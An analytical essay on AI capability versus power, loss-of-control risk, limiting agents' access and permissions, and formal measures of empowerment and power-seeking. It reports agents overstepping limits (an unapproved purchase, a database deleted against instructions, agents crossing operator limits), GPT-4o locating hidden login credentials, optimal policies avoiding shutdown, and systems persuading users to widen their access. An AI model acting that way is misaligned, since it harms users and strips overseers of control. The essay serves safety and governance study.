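In 2025 Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. Alexander's group expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that most claims about what it can't do would be irrelevant.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that intelligence is too poorly defined to rank species by it. In reply, the AI Futures Project borrowed a 2017 parody in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues used the standard objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size is poorly defined too. It isn't obvious whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human, or whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if size means weight. Garfinkel and colleagues also mocked the idea that AI should be compared with people who have AI, by pointing out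 that a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than either alone. But these puzzles matter only in close cases, and a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. The AI Futures Project says the same is true of intelligence, since Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew even if nobody can settle whether he was smarter than Einstein.

The parody is a good response to the claim that "superintelligence" is meaningless. It doesn't address the claim Narayanan and Kapoor considered more important, that AI's effects depend on power. A machine can exceed people in some respect, as a jumbo jet does in size, but that doesn't establish who controls it.

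The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why AI should stop improving near the level of the best humans. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million, and better tools and methods keep raising the standard. Assuming that today's champion has reached the limit would be like mistaking the fastest human's running speed, 25 miles an hour, for the speed of light. This is a good reason not to assume that the best humans mark the limit, but it doesn't show how much better than them it is possible to be at any particular task.

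Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects because hospitals, courts and factories have to change before they can use AI well. The AI Futures Project's most important reply is that AI companies have much less to change. Their staff are experts, few regulations stop them from using their own models, and much of their work is done on computers. The project therefore expects rapid adoption there to drive rapid growth in capability, whatever happens in hospitals. It also cites military contracts and doctors' use of chatbots as signs of fast adoption elsewhere.

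So slow adoption across the economy is poor evidence that AI research will be slow. The group is less convincing when it says companies with superintelligence could use it to overcome the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether superior intelligence can make institutions comply.

On security, the reply uses a joke by James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password and some care with email will usually stop everyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad. The joke's serious point is that ordinary computer security depends on defenders knowing which of their own programs they can trust, attackers spending limited resources on any one target, and the legal order surviving the attack. People who defend against a foreign intelligence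 service can't rely on all of these conditions, so they also have to check whether their own staff are working for the enemy. The AI Futures Project values controls on AI while systems are near human level, mainly because they give people more time. It thinks the best defence against a superintelligence is to make sure the system doesn't want to attack.

The analogy gives a stronger reason to value loyalty than to think controls are hopeless. Intelligence services catch one another's spies, and they restrict what even their own vetted staff can see because vetting sometimes fails. An organisation that took the comparison seriously would want both aligned systems and strict limits on access.

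### Where the two sides talk past each other

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the reply "mostly talks past us", and they declined to answer it point by point. They have a good case on human ability. The AI Futures Project had argued that there was no evolutionary pressure on the African savannah to produce the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor meant people with training, data and computers, not unaided brains, and they asked whether Alexander thought they would expect a time-travelling savannah-dweller to predict elections. The history of better forecasting methods, which the reply cited against them, fits their view quite well.

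The two sides also mean different things by adoption. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, which Narayanan and Kapoor call deployment. For them, diffusion requires people to use the feature and change how they work. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

That figure doesn't refute the argument about AI companies, though, because the habits of ordinary ChatGPT users are weak evidence of how the people who build the models use them. Narayanan and Kapoor still hold that better technical design can't remove the external bottlenecks, while Alexander and his colleagues think it can remove many of them. They disagree about how the world works, so clearer definitions won't settle the dispute.

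On security, too, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in control without alignment starts from their premise that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. The Mossad comparison is about what happens if that premise is false. Their conclusion about control therefore offers little reassurance to someone who thinks it might be false, even if their advice is right for current systems.

### Diminishing returns outside the system

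Bostrom's account of self-improvement can be written as an equation, which makes it easier to see what the external bottlenecks would have to do. He proposed that a system's intelligence, I, grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, O, divided by its "recalcitrance", R, which is its resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O / R

A system that works on improving itself contributes more effort as it becomes more intelligent. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance to improvement stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, pointed out that resistance might rise too, perhaps because the system finds the easy improvements first. If resistance rises linearly with intelligence, the rate of growth levels off and there is no intelligence explosion.

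For example, suppose O equals I and intelligence starts at 1. After ten units of time, intelligence reaches about 22,000 if R stays at 1, but only about 9 if R equals I + 1.

Benthall then asked how hard it would be for a system to improve at prediction, which both hacking and manipulation require. It could make its calculations more accurate, but only until they were perfect. It could make them faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from different assumptions, but without evidence it would have no intelligent way to choose them. Or it could get better data, but only by interacting with the world. A system could therefore improve only to a limited extent by rewriting its own code, and to improve further it would need hardware and data from its surroundings. Benthall suggested that regulators who control computing hardware and data storage may matter more than the people who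 design algorithms.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about external limits, but Benthall accepts that it isn't decisive. The result depends heavily on how fast resistance rises. In the example, if resistance rose only with the square root of intelligence, intelligence would eventually grow roughly with the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth but still accelerating. Intelligence also has no agreed unit, so steady growth on one scale might be explosive on another, and the equation doesn't show how much power each extra unit would bring.

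The limits Benthall identifies may also be very high. A system could fall far short of perfect calculation and still calculate far better than people. Data is another limit, but an AI company may already have much of what a more efficient learner would need. The AI Futures Project observed in 2025 that people were having a few hundred million conversations a day with ChatGPT, and asked how good at learning a system would have to be to extract something useful from them.

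An agent with a cloud account can also already rent more hardware. Benthall's argument therefore holds for such an agent only as long as somebody limits what it can buy, and Carlsmith's point about Bob applies to that limit too.

### Authority and trust

A newer objection is that power over people comes mostly from other people. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, notes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel, who writes and podcasts about AI, thinks power depends more on the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. An American president has great power because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Training a model to be very good at coding doesn't give it anything similar.

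Patel accepts that AI could seek power, but expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. This is a bigger problem for Bostrom's scenario than for Carlsmith's argument, because Carlsmith thinks AI systems might gain much of their power peacefully, by providing valuable goods and services.

Readers who replied to Patel pointed out that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. One added that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and transfer memories. Copies could do much of the work a person needs colleagues for. But they would still need customers, banks and officials who recognise their contracts, unless they could deceive or coerce people into cooperating.

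Patel's own historical example partly supports both sides. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, so his ability brought him little power. But many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire. If AI follows the same pattern, much of the power it creates will go first to the companies and governments that own it, and they will decide how much of it to delegate to the AI systems.

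## The view that risk work should start with what surrounds the system

Hospitals, banks and ministries have to decide what an AI system may read, change and send while researchers still disagree about how far capability can go. Some researchers start from those decisions, which they can do without agreeing with Narayanan and Kapoor that superintelligence is incoherent, or with Bostrom that it would get around most restrictions. Both sides can accept that, for the systems people are deploying today, less access usually means less harm when something goes wrong.

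The fullest statement of this view is *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which Stix and colleagues published in November 2025, mainly for policymakers. They use "loss of control" to mean something severe. They searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its cost. All 12 estimates exceeded $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government risk assessment. Four of these scenarios ended in human extinction, and in the other eight people could still contain the damage, perhaps at great cost.

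### Why not start with capabilities

Stix and colleagues say that a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be "intuitive and ideal". They chose not to build one because they think researchers don't yet agree on enough to make it work.

Researchers disagree about which capabilities matter. Stix and colleagues compared the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI with the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment that resulted from a summit of governments. Both cover deception, self-replication and the ability to do AI research. The Safety Report also covers persuasion, hacking and the ability to infer what people believe. The Code includes power-seeking, which is better described as a behaviour than a capability.

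Researchers also disagree about what each capability consists of. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" means roughly that a system can keep itself running and spread without help, but they dispute whether a system has to copy itself to be dangerous in this way. The categories also keep changing. In 2024 Google DeepMind grouped deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals, with other kinds of deception and persuasion. A year later its researchers treated deceptive alignment as a separate area with its own subcategories.

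Finally, nobody knows how good a system would have to be at any of these things before it could cause a loss of control. Several companies have set capability thresholds, but they didn't define them in terms of this risk. A system that is fairly good at both deception and hacking might be more dangerous than one that excels at only one of them, yet stay below a separate threshold for each skill.

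The missing thresholds are a bigger obstacle than the differences between the lists. A regulator could act on the capabilities that appear on both lists and argue about the rest later, but a rule has to specify when it applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that question still open in February 2026.

Research on intrinsic factors has advanced since then. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) treats loss of control as something that happens only when a system has a misaligned motive, the ability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. The researchers measured these with 29 tasks, and the scores predicted how often each model failed in simulated risk scenarios. This weakens the case for setting capabilities and propensities aside, although the researchers say the field still needs more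 realistic simulations. A hospital also couldn't tell from such a score which of its records an agent should be able to change.

An experiment from September 2026 more directly supports starting with the surroundings. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), researchers gave agents legitimate tasks and independently varied the task's urgency, whether the agent's working context still contained the operator's limits, and whether the agent had an opportunity to overstep them. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), which reviews this work, agents across 1,800 runs overstepped the limits only when they had both lost information about them and had the opportunity. They stopped overstepping when the researchers restored the limits.

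In this experiment, a reminder worked as well as removing the opportunity. But the agents had legitimate tasks, and the researchers did not model a malicious adversary. A reminder would probably do little to stop a system that was trying to cross the boundary, while removing the opportunity would still stop it unless it could create another one.

### Judging the deployment context

Stix and colleagues count both the use and the environment as part of the deployment context. Their examples of a military archive tool and a military targeting system, which could run on the same model, show why. A ban on AI in the armed forces would stop the harmless archive tool along with the dangerous targeting system, and a rule based only on the model's capability would treat the two alike.

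They call a context "high-stakes" when a malfunction could have severe effects and the setting is so complex, or leaves so little time to respond, that one failure is likely to set off others. A malfunction needn't be more likely in such a context than anywhere else. If the archive tool misreads a name, a historian can correct it next year, but a targeting system that misreads a location may get people killed before anyone checks.

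Their list of high-stakes settings includes critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and the military, because both recur in the scenarios they collected. They add AI research itself, since some researchers fear that AI could speed up its own development and rapidly become far more capable. They would reject a few deployments, such as giving an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

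Stix and colleagues recommend that an organisation first describe the use and the environment and decide whether together they are high-stakes. Whatever the answer, it should then work out how a failure could spread to connected systems, partly by having people try to make the system fail. The second step matters even for the archive tool, because a misread name would no longer be harmless if another program automatically copied the tool's transcriptions into a database that targeting staff relied on.

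### Limiting access and permissions

Stix and colleagues recommend that an organisation first ask whether the task needs each form of access. If it does, the organisation should consider everything that access makes possible, including harmful uses, and then use permissions to rule out as much of that as it can.

Permissions should follow the principle of least privilege, and the organisation should also weigh the oversight it gives up by granting them. A system permitted to run any code on a computer can act without its user knowing. Stix and colleagues warn that a future system might persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more access or permissions.

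Stix and colleagues describe two incidents that show why restricting an agent's access is safer than relying on instructions. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before buying anything, but the agent made a purchase for someone who had only told it to find the cheapest option. A coding agent deleted a database although its user had told it not to make changes. If Operator had had no means of payment, or the coding agent had only been able to read the database, the same errors would have been harmless. Stix and colleagues don't count either case as loss of control, because the damage was small and easy to contain.

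*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of limiting AI agents among several parties. Developers should tie permissions to the current task instead of the agent's lasting identity. Organisations that deploy agents should require fresh authorisation for anything outside that task, and cloud platforms should provide isolated environments for agents, with restricted access to files and networks. This division suits an agent with a cloud account because no single party controls everything the agent can reach.

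### The email assistant and the cloud account

Stix and colleagues consider an assistant that summarises and answers a person's email, assuming an ordinary inbox with low stakes. Their starting proposal gives the assistant access to email, the calendar, the internet and the user's files, and permission to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments. The table shows the cuts they suggest and what the user would probably lose with each.

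| Proposed access or permission | What the assistant keeps | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None | The assistant can't look up facts for a reply |
| Deleting messages | Archiving them | Very little |
| All files on the computer | One folder that only the user can fill | The user has to choose the files |
| The whole inbox | The current conversation | Replies can't draw on earlier messages |
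| Calendar details | Free and busy times | The assistant can't tell which appointments could move |
| Downloading any attachment | Small files of safer types, or none | The user has to open the others |

Most of these cuts have little effect on the assistant's usefulness, because answering email is a limited task. The permission to send messages is harder to restrict. Stix and colleagues suggest that the user could approve each message first, which would prevent some leaks but defeat much of the purpose of having an assistant. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry applies too, since someone who approves fifty messages a day may soon stop reading them. The restricted folder doesn't depend on the user's attention in the same way.

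The example leaves out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message and the assistant follows them. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this, but it is a large omission for a system that reads email from strangers. Their restrictions would still help, because an attacker who took over the assistant could reach only one conversation and one folder, instead of years of correspondence and every file on the computer.

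They mention cloud accounts as a dangerous kind of access but don't work through an example. Suppose a small shop wants an agent to maintain its website, and considers the service from Cloudflare and Stripe that lets agents open accounts, buy subscriptions and register domains. The shop already has an account and a domain, so the agent doesn't need permission to create either. Its digital key should let it update only this site, not issue further keys. If the agent needs to spend money, the shop should set a single limit across all providers, because Stripe's default limit applies to each provider separately.

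The restricted agent could still repair the site and publish new pages. It couldn't move the site to a cheaper provider, or rent much more capacity at midnight when a sale brought in ten times the usual number of visitors. The shop might accept those limits, but a customer who wanted an agent to launch a new online business every week probably wouldn't, because most of that job would be opening accounts and buying services. How much usefulness an agent loses when its access is limited therefore depends heavily on how open-ended its task is.

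### Two related frameworks

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* named two key requirements for loss of control. AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, and some of them would have to use those capabilities. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add a third requirement, that the systems be deployed where they have, or can gain, the opportunity to cause harm.

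They pick out three features of the environment: criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes the AI interacts with, such as an energy grid. Access and permissions mean much the same as in the *Playbook*, which uses a high-stakes label in place of criticality. They note, for example, that a system with access to cloud computing may be able to create new computing resources or copy a model elsewhere, while a customer service chatbot cannot.

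Charlotte Stix was in the group that wrote the 2026 edition, so the similarity isn't independent confirmation. But Kapoor was also in the group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Although they may not endorse every sentence, their involvement suggests that people who doubt superintelligence can accept this way of dividing up the problem.

Bengio and colleagues also reported that models could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to replicate themselves, such as passing the identity checks for cloud computing. Two months later, Cloudflare and Stripe announced their service for agents, in which the agent has no such check to pass because Stripe vouches for the user. This obstacle became less important without any improvement in the models, so someone who tracked only their capabilities would have missed the change.

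Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a more abstract version. They summarise how a system acting largely by itself could come to matter:

capability + autonomy + access → potential for consequential external action

Autonomy here means how far a system can choose and carry out actions with little human intervention. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the plus signs stand for a combination of properties, not addition. If the properties were added, enough capability would make up for having no access, so a highly capable model that nobody could reach would count as dangerous.

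Multiplication would fail differently, because a single zero would make the whole product zero. A system with no autonomy would be rated as posing no risk, even though a criminal could still follow its advice. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore also reject a universal product. The arrow in their schema leads only to a potential for action, and they say it takes a separate argument to show why harm would follow.

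They later expand the idea into an expression for a system's effective power:

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here c stands for cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for delegated authority, k for coordination and links with other systems, and η for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. Knight Capital's trading program had very little cognitive capability but a lot of autonomy, access to resources and delegated authority.

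Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify the function F or assume that increasing a factor always increases risk, since extra resources could support better monitoring. That caution is sensible, but it means nobody can use the expression to calculate which of two deployments is more dangerous, so it works best as a list of factors to check.

### Limits cost usefulness

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that restricting a system's access also limits the good it can do, and they expect the economic and strategic rewards for granting broad access to grow as systems improve.

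This drawback may be partly avoidable. Organisations have usually given people permissions according to their job, because nobody could issue a new set for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent receives its task as text, so software can read the task and work out the permissions as it assigns it. The researchers found this feasible, but say it needs more work before organisations can deploy it. An agent could then have broad access over the course of a month while holding little of it at any one time.

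They also argue that this protection should last as agents become more capable, because even a very capable agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued. That is true, but an agent might still find a credential issued to someone else.

Limits can also vary with the stakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes light restrictions for low-risk work and, in areas such as healthcare, stricter ones that adapt to the risk. When one agent hands part of its task to another, it should pass on only part of its permissions. These methods remove access that a task doesn't need. They can't remove much in the case of the customer who wants a new business every week, because that task requires broad access.

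### Harmless permissions can combine

An organisation might approve every permission separately and still create a dangerous system. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examines "skills", add-ons for AI agents. One of its safety rules forbids any skill that can both read files and send data over a network, because such a skill could leak private documents. A skill that only reads files passes, and so does one that only sends data, but an agent with both installed has the combination the rule was meant to prevent.

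They propose applying the same rule to everything installed on the agent as a whole, instead of to each skill separately. They also found that the combination of skills only makes a leak possible, and that the underlying model's disposition determines whether it happens, so checking combinations doesn't make propensity irrelevant.

Stix and colleagues notice such a pair in their email example, where access to files plus permission to send messages could lead to a confidential document being leaked. But their checklist covers access and permissions one at a time. A careful person can spot the dangerous pairs among six items, but 50 items make 1,225 pairs. Some dangers also need three or more permissions together, so software would have to do much of the checking.

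Real incidents also support this view. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) examines security failures involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one, the risk came from a combination of factors, including shared credentials, network services the agent could reach, and a large reasoning budget. The paper recommends that security reviewers test what an agent can reach using all its tools together.

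Even a complete list of an agent's permissions may understate its reach. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that this reach can also depend on what other agents do under its influence. Combinations of skills can also create risks without adding any permissions. In an example from *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), an auditing skill reports that a risk is acceptable under the stated policy, and the agent later mistakes this for formal approval. Because a better permission list wouldn't prevent this mistake, the organisation would need a form of approval that an agent can't confuse with advice, such as a code that only an authorised person can issue.

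### The risk of a setting may be invisible in advance

The framework requires someone to judge the stakes before deployment, and one of the 12 costed scenarios in the *Playbook* shows how hard this can be. In the scenario, taken from a 2023 paper by Critch and Russell, an AI email helper gradually makes a large part of the population anxious and distrustful, and it takes years for everyone to notice. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at about $6.3 billion a year, assuming that an extra one per cent of American adults develop an anxiety disorder.

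Yet their worked example concludes that an email assistant for an ordinary inbox is not high-stakes. Both judgements are reasonable, because a bad assistant is a nuisance in one inbox but could change how a society communicates if it were in a hundred million. But the person filling in the checklist sees only one deployment, so somebody else, probably the developer or a regulator, would have to look at all of them together.

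Risk can also grow after a sound decision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies methods from safety engineering to AI and finds that ordinary use can gradually reduce safety margins even when no component fails. The simplest defence is to repeat the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, as Stix and colleagues recommend.

Repeating it helps only if someone can act on the result. The same safety engineering study found that published governance frameworks specify who may expand a deployment but not who may shrink it. A company could therefore discover that an agent has become too risky and have nobody responsible for taking away its access. This problem is easier to fix than the uncertainty about capabilities, since the company can assign that responsibility before it deploys the agent.

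### What the framework still needs from work on capabilities

Stix and colleagues present their framework as a complement to research on capabilities and propensities, which they call "fundamental". They expect the framework to reduce risk in the near future but think it may stop working later. More capable systems might persuade people to give them more access, or get round limits in ways nobody can foresee. Competition also pushes organisations to loosen those limits. They fear this would eventually produce a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong.

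The framework also depends on knowing something about the system's capabilities from the start. The checklist has reviewers consider what undesirable behaviour a form of access would unlock given those capabilities, and whether the system could manipulate its users. Reviewers don't need an agreed threshold for loss of control, which is a real advantage, but they can't answer either question without evaluating the model enough to know roughly what it can do.

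This matters most when a company replaces the model and changes nothing else. An email assistant that writes clumsy messages can do only limited harm with permission to send them. A much more persuasive model with the same permission might convince a colleague to share a password. Stix and colleagues would therefore repeat the assessment after such a change.

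## What to measure: tasks solved or changes to the world

A company that replaces the model behind its email assistant can give the new model a series of tasks and count how many it solves, or it can work out what the assistant could now change in customers' inboxes, the company's accounts and anything connected to them. The task score is evidence about capability, while the estimate of possible changes comes closer to measuring power because it depends on access and permissions as well as on the model. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability falls between the two because it is based on tasks that bring power.

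Researchers have given both ideas exact mathematical definitions. These definitions are impractical for work such as running a hospital's procurement, but they make it easy to see which facts about a system affect its score.

### Success averaged over every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

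Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that fixes the probabilities of what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets. The reward stands for the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
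- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. If one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.4 in the other adds 0.1125 to its score. With those results reversed, it would add only 0.075.

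Simple environments count for more because an agent never knows for certain which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent favors the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen, which is Occam's razor. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weighting is awkward for risk analysis because a national power grid takes a very long program to describe, so an agent's performance there would hardly affect its score.

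Legg and Hutter accept that a specialized program can score very low on their measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does badly because it can only play chess, and a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Knight Capital's trading program would also have scored very low, despite the damage it did.

The formula sums over every environment in E and has no term for where the system is actually run, so connecting a model to a company's bank account doesn't change its score. Universal intelligence is therefore a fairly pure measure of capability, but it can't be calculated, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Ordinary benchmarks are a rough substitute, with a small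 sample of environments and weights that their designers choose.

### What an agent's actions could change

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that depends on the agent's situation. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can convey to its own later observations. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, explain the appeal by asking whether you would rather own a corkscrew. Most people would, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. Their formula is:

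Empowerment(r) = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(S; A | r)

- r is the present state of the world.
- A is the action the agent takes, or a sequence of actions.
- S is what its sensors register afterwards.
- p(a) is the probability with which the agent chooses each action.
- I(S; A | r) is mutual information, measured in bits. It is the amount by which knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about S.

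When every action has a certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. Suppose an agent that handles a customer's complaint can leave it open, close it, pass it to a colleague or mark it as spam. Those 4 outcomes give 2 bits, because 2² = 4. The firm then lets the agent attach a refund of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 to any of these decisions. There are now 16 outcomes, which give 4 bits, so the agent's empowerment has doubled without any change to the model.

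Controls lower the figure in the same way. If a manager must approve each refund and always refuses, the agent can again reach only four outcomes, or 2 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment.

The agent's skill does not affect the result. Salge and colleagues note that the maximum assumes a controller free to choose any action, whatever strategy it actually follows. A program that picked refunds at random would have the same 4 bits as an experienced clerk. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise uses the maximum to score a situation rather than to predict what anyone will do in it.

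The importance of the outcomes doesn't affect the measure either. Permission to choose among four fonts would add the same 2 bits as permission to choose among four refunds. The problem is worse when an agent has both email and file access. An agent that can send any message already has an astronomical number of possible outcomes. Letting it read confidential files makes a leak a practical danger but adds almost nothing to that number, because the agent could in principle have typed the same words by luck.

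A third problem is that the definition counts only what the agent itself observes. Knight's program no longer had a working count of completed trades, so it could not detect much of its effect on the market, and those undetected effects would add nothing to its empowerment. A risk assessor should therefore let S stand for what happens to customers or share prices, whether or not the agent can detect it. The assessor also has to choose a time horizon, because the agent with a cloud account can reach far more outcomes in a month than in a minute.

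### How well an agent could pursue many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They needed a precise version of it for a theorem: in many simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. They write the measure in capitals:

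POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over goals R drawn from D, of [V*(R, s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent starts in.
- R is a goal, expressed as a reward for each state, and R(s) is the reward for the starting state.
- D is the range of goals under consideration, with a probability for each.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.
- V*(R, s, γ) is the total reward that the best possible strategy would earn from s.

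Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being where it is. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the complaint agent's choice of outcome is permanent, and each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The best of N such outcomes is worth N/(N + 1) on average, so the agent's POWER is 4/5, or 0.80, before the firm allows refunds and 16/17, or about 0.94, afterwards. Allowing refunds doubled the agent's empowerment but raises its POWER by less than a fifth, because one of the original four outcomes was usually fairly good already.

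An assessor who worries about fraud can choose different goals, assigning a value of 1 to a closed complaint with a $1,000 refund and 0 to every other outcome. POWER then goes from 0 to 1 when the firm grants the permission. This is the numerical counterpart of judging a system's criticality, and it requires the same judgement about which outcomes matter. Turner and colleagues stress that POWER depends heavily on this judgement, since someone who cared only about the agent being shut down would have to give the shutdown state the highest POWER.

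This formula too leaves out skill, because V* assumes a perfect strategy. Turner and colleagues note that you could pick the winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say you have the power to win. They therefore offer a second version that replaces the best possible strategy with the best one the agent knows. They illustrate it with an environment that has five final outcomes, two of which require one exact action out of an enormous number. If outcomes are again worth random amounts between 0 and 1, an agent that acts blindly has a POWER of 0.50. Its POWER rises to 0.75 once it has learned to reach the three easy outcomes, and to about 0.83 once it can reach all five.

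Nothing in that environment changed, so this is the reverse of the refund example. The second version of POWER is the most useful of these definitions for the dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents, because either a new permission or a better agent can raise it. It doesn't settle the dispute, since it can't be used to predict which increase will be larger in practice. Turner and colleagues also worked with small, fully visible environments and caution that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

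### Estimating empowerment for language models

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define a version of empowerment that depends on the agent's skill. Their "effective empowerment" measures how much information the agent's actual choices carry about what happens later, rather than the maximum they could carry. To estimate it, they record many runs and turn the text of each observation and action into a list of numbers. They then train a network to identify which later state followed from a given moment, with and without the agent's action as input. The gap between the two scores measures how much difference the action made. In small puzzles where the true value was known, the estimates tracked it closely.

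The estimates rose and fell with ability. In a puzzle about moving through a grid of boxes, removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered an agent's estimate from 0.19 bits to 0.01. On simulated websites, effective empowerment correlated strongly with success in three of four areas. The exception was shopping, where the agents could easily reach the right pages but had trouble reasoning about prices.

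In the most interesting experiment for risk analysis, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step, and never without that memory. The approximated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the approximation can.) The researchers never specified that logging in was important, so a monitor of this kind might detect an agent gaining access that nobody thought to list.

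It would also raise false alarms. In a customer service test, the smaller models invented so many invalid commands that they produced a wide variety of error messages, which the program scored as influence. Song and colleagues add that their measure leaves out indirect influence on other people's beliefs and decisions, which is a large gap for anyone worried about manipulation.

| Measure | Does a new permission change it? | Does more skill change it? | Does the importance of outcomes change it? |
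|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No | Yes | Only through the rewards in each environment |
| Empowerment | Yes | No | No |
| POWER | Yes | Only in the version for imperfect agents | Yes, if the assessor chooses goals that reflect it |
| Effective empowerment | Yes, if the agent uses it | Yes | No |

### Company thresholds

AI companies publish thresholds in words rather than using these formulas. A model that reaches a threshold triggers stronger safeguards. Some thresholds describe a task the model can complete, and others describe an effect on the world.

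The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for AI research, one based on tasks solved and the other on changes to the world. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI. An evaluator can test for the lower threshold by giving the model a junior researcher's assignments. The higher one also depends on how much computing power is available for experiments and how fast people can act on the results.

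OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, accepted either kind of evidence for its "Critical" level of self-improvement. One was a superhuman research-scientist agent, which OpenAI called a leading indicator. The other, which it called a lagging indicator, was a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company can confirm the second only after several months of accelerated progress have already happened.

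The same framework's "High" level for biological and chemical weapons concerned help to novices, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. The threshold was defined by a model's effect on what people can do, measured against a fixed baseline. The standard could slip if each new model were instead compared with the one before it. But a model could cross the threshold while adding little to what a novice can already get from last year's models, so crossing it doesn't show how much releasing the model would change.

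### One model with two scores

Even a puzzle score depends on the software around the model, although task tests look independent of their surroundings. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules by trial and error, and the score depends on how few actions it takes compared with people.

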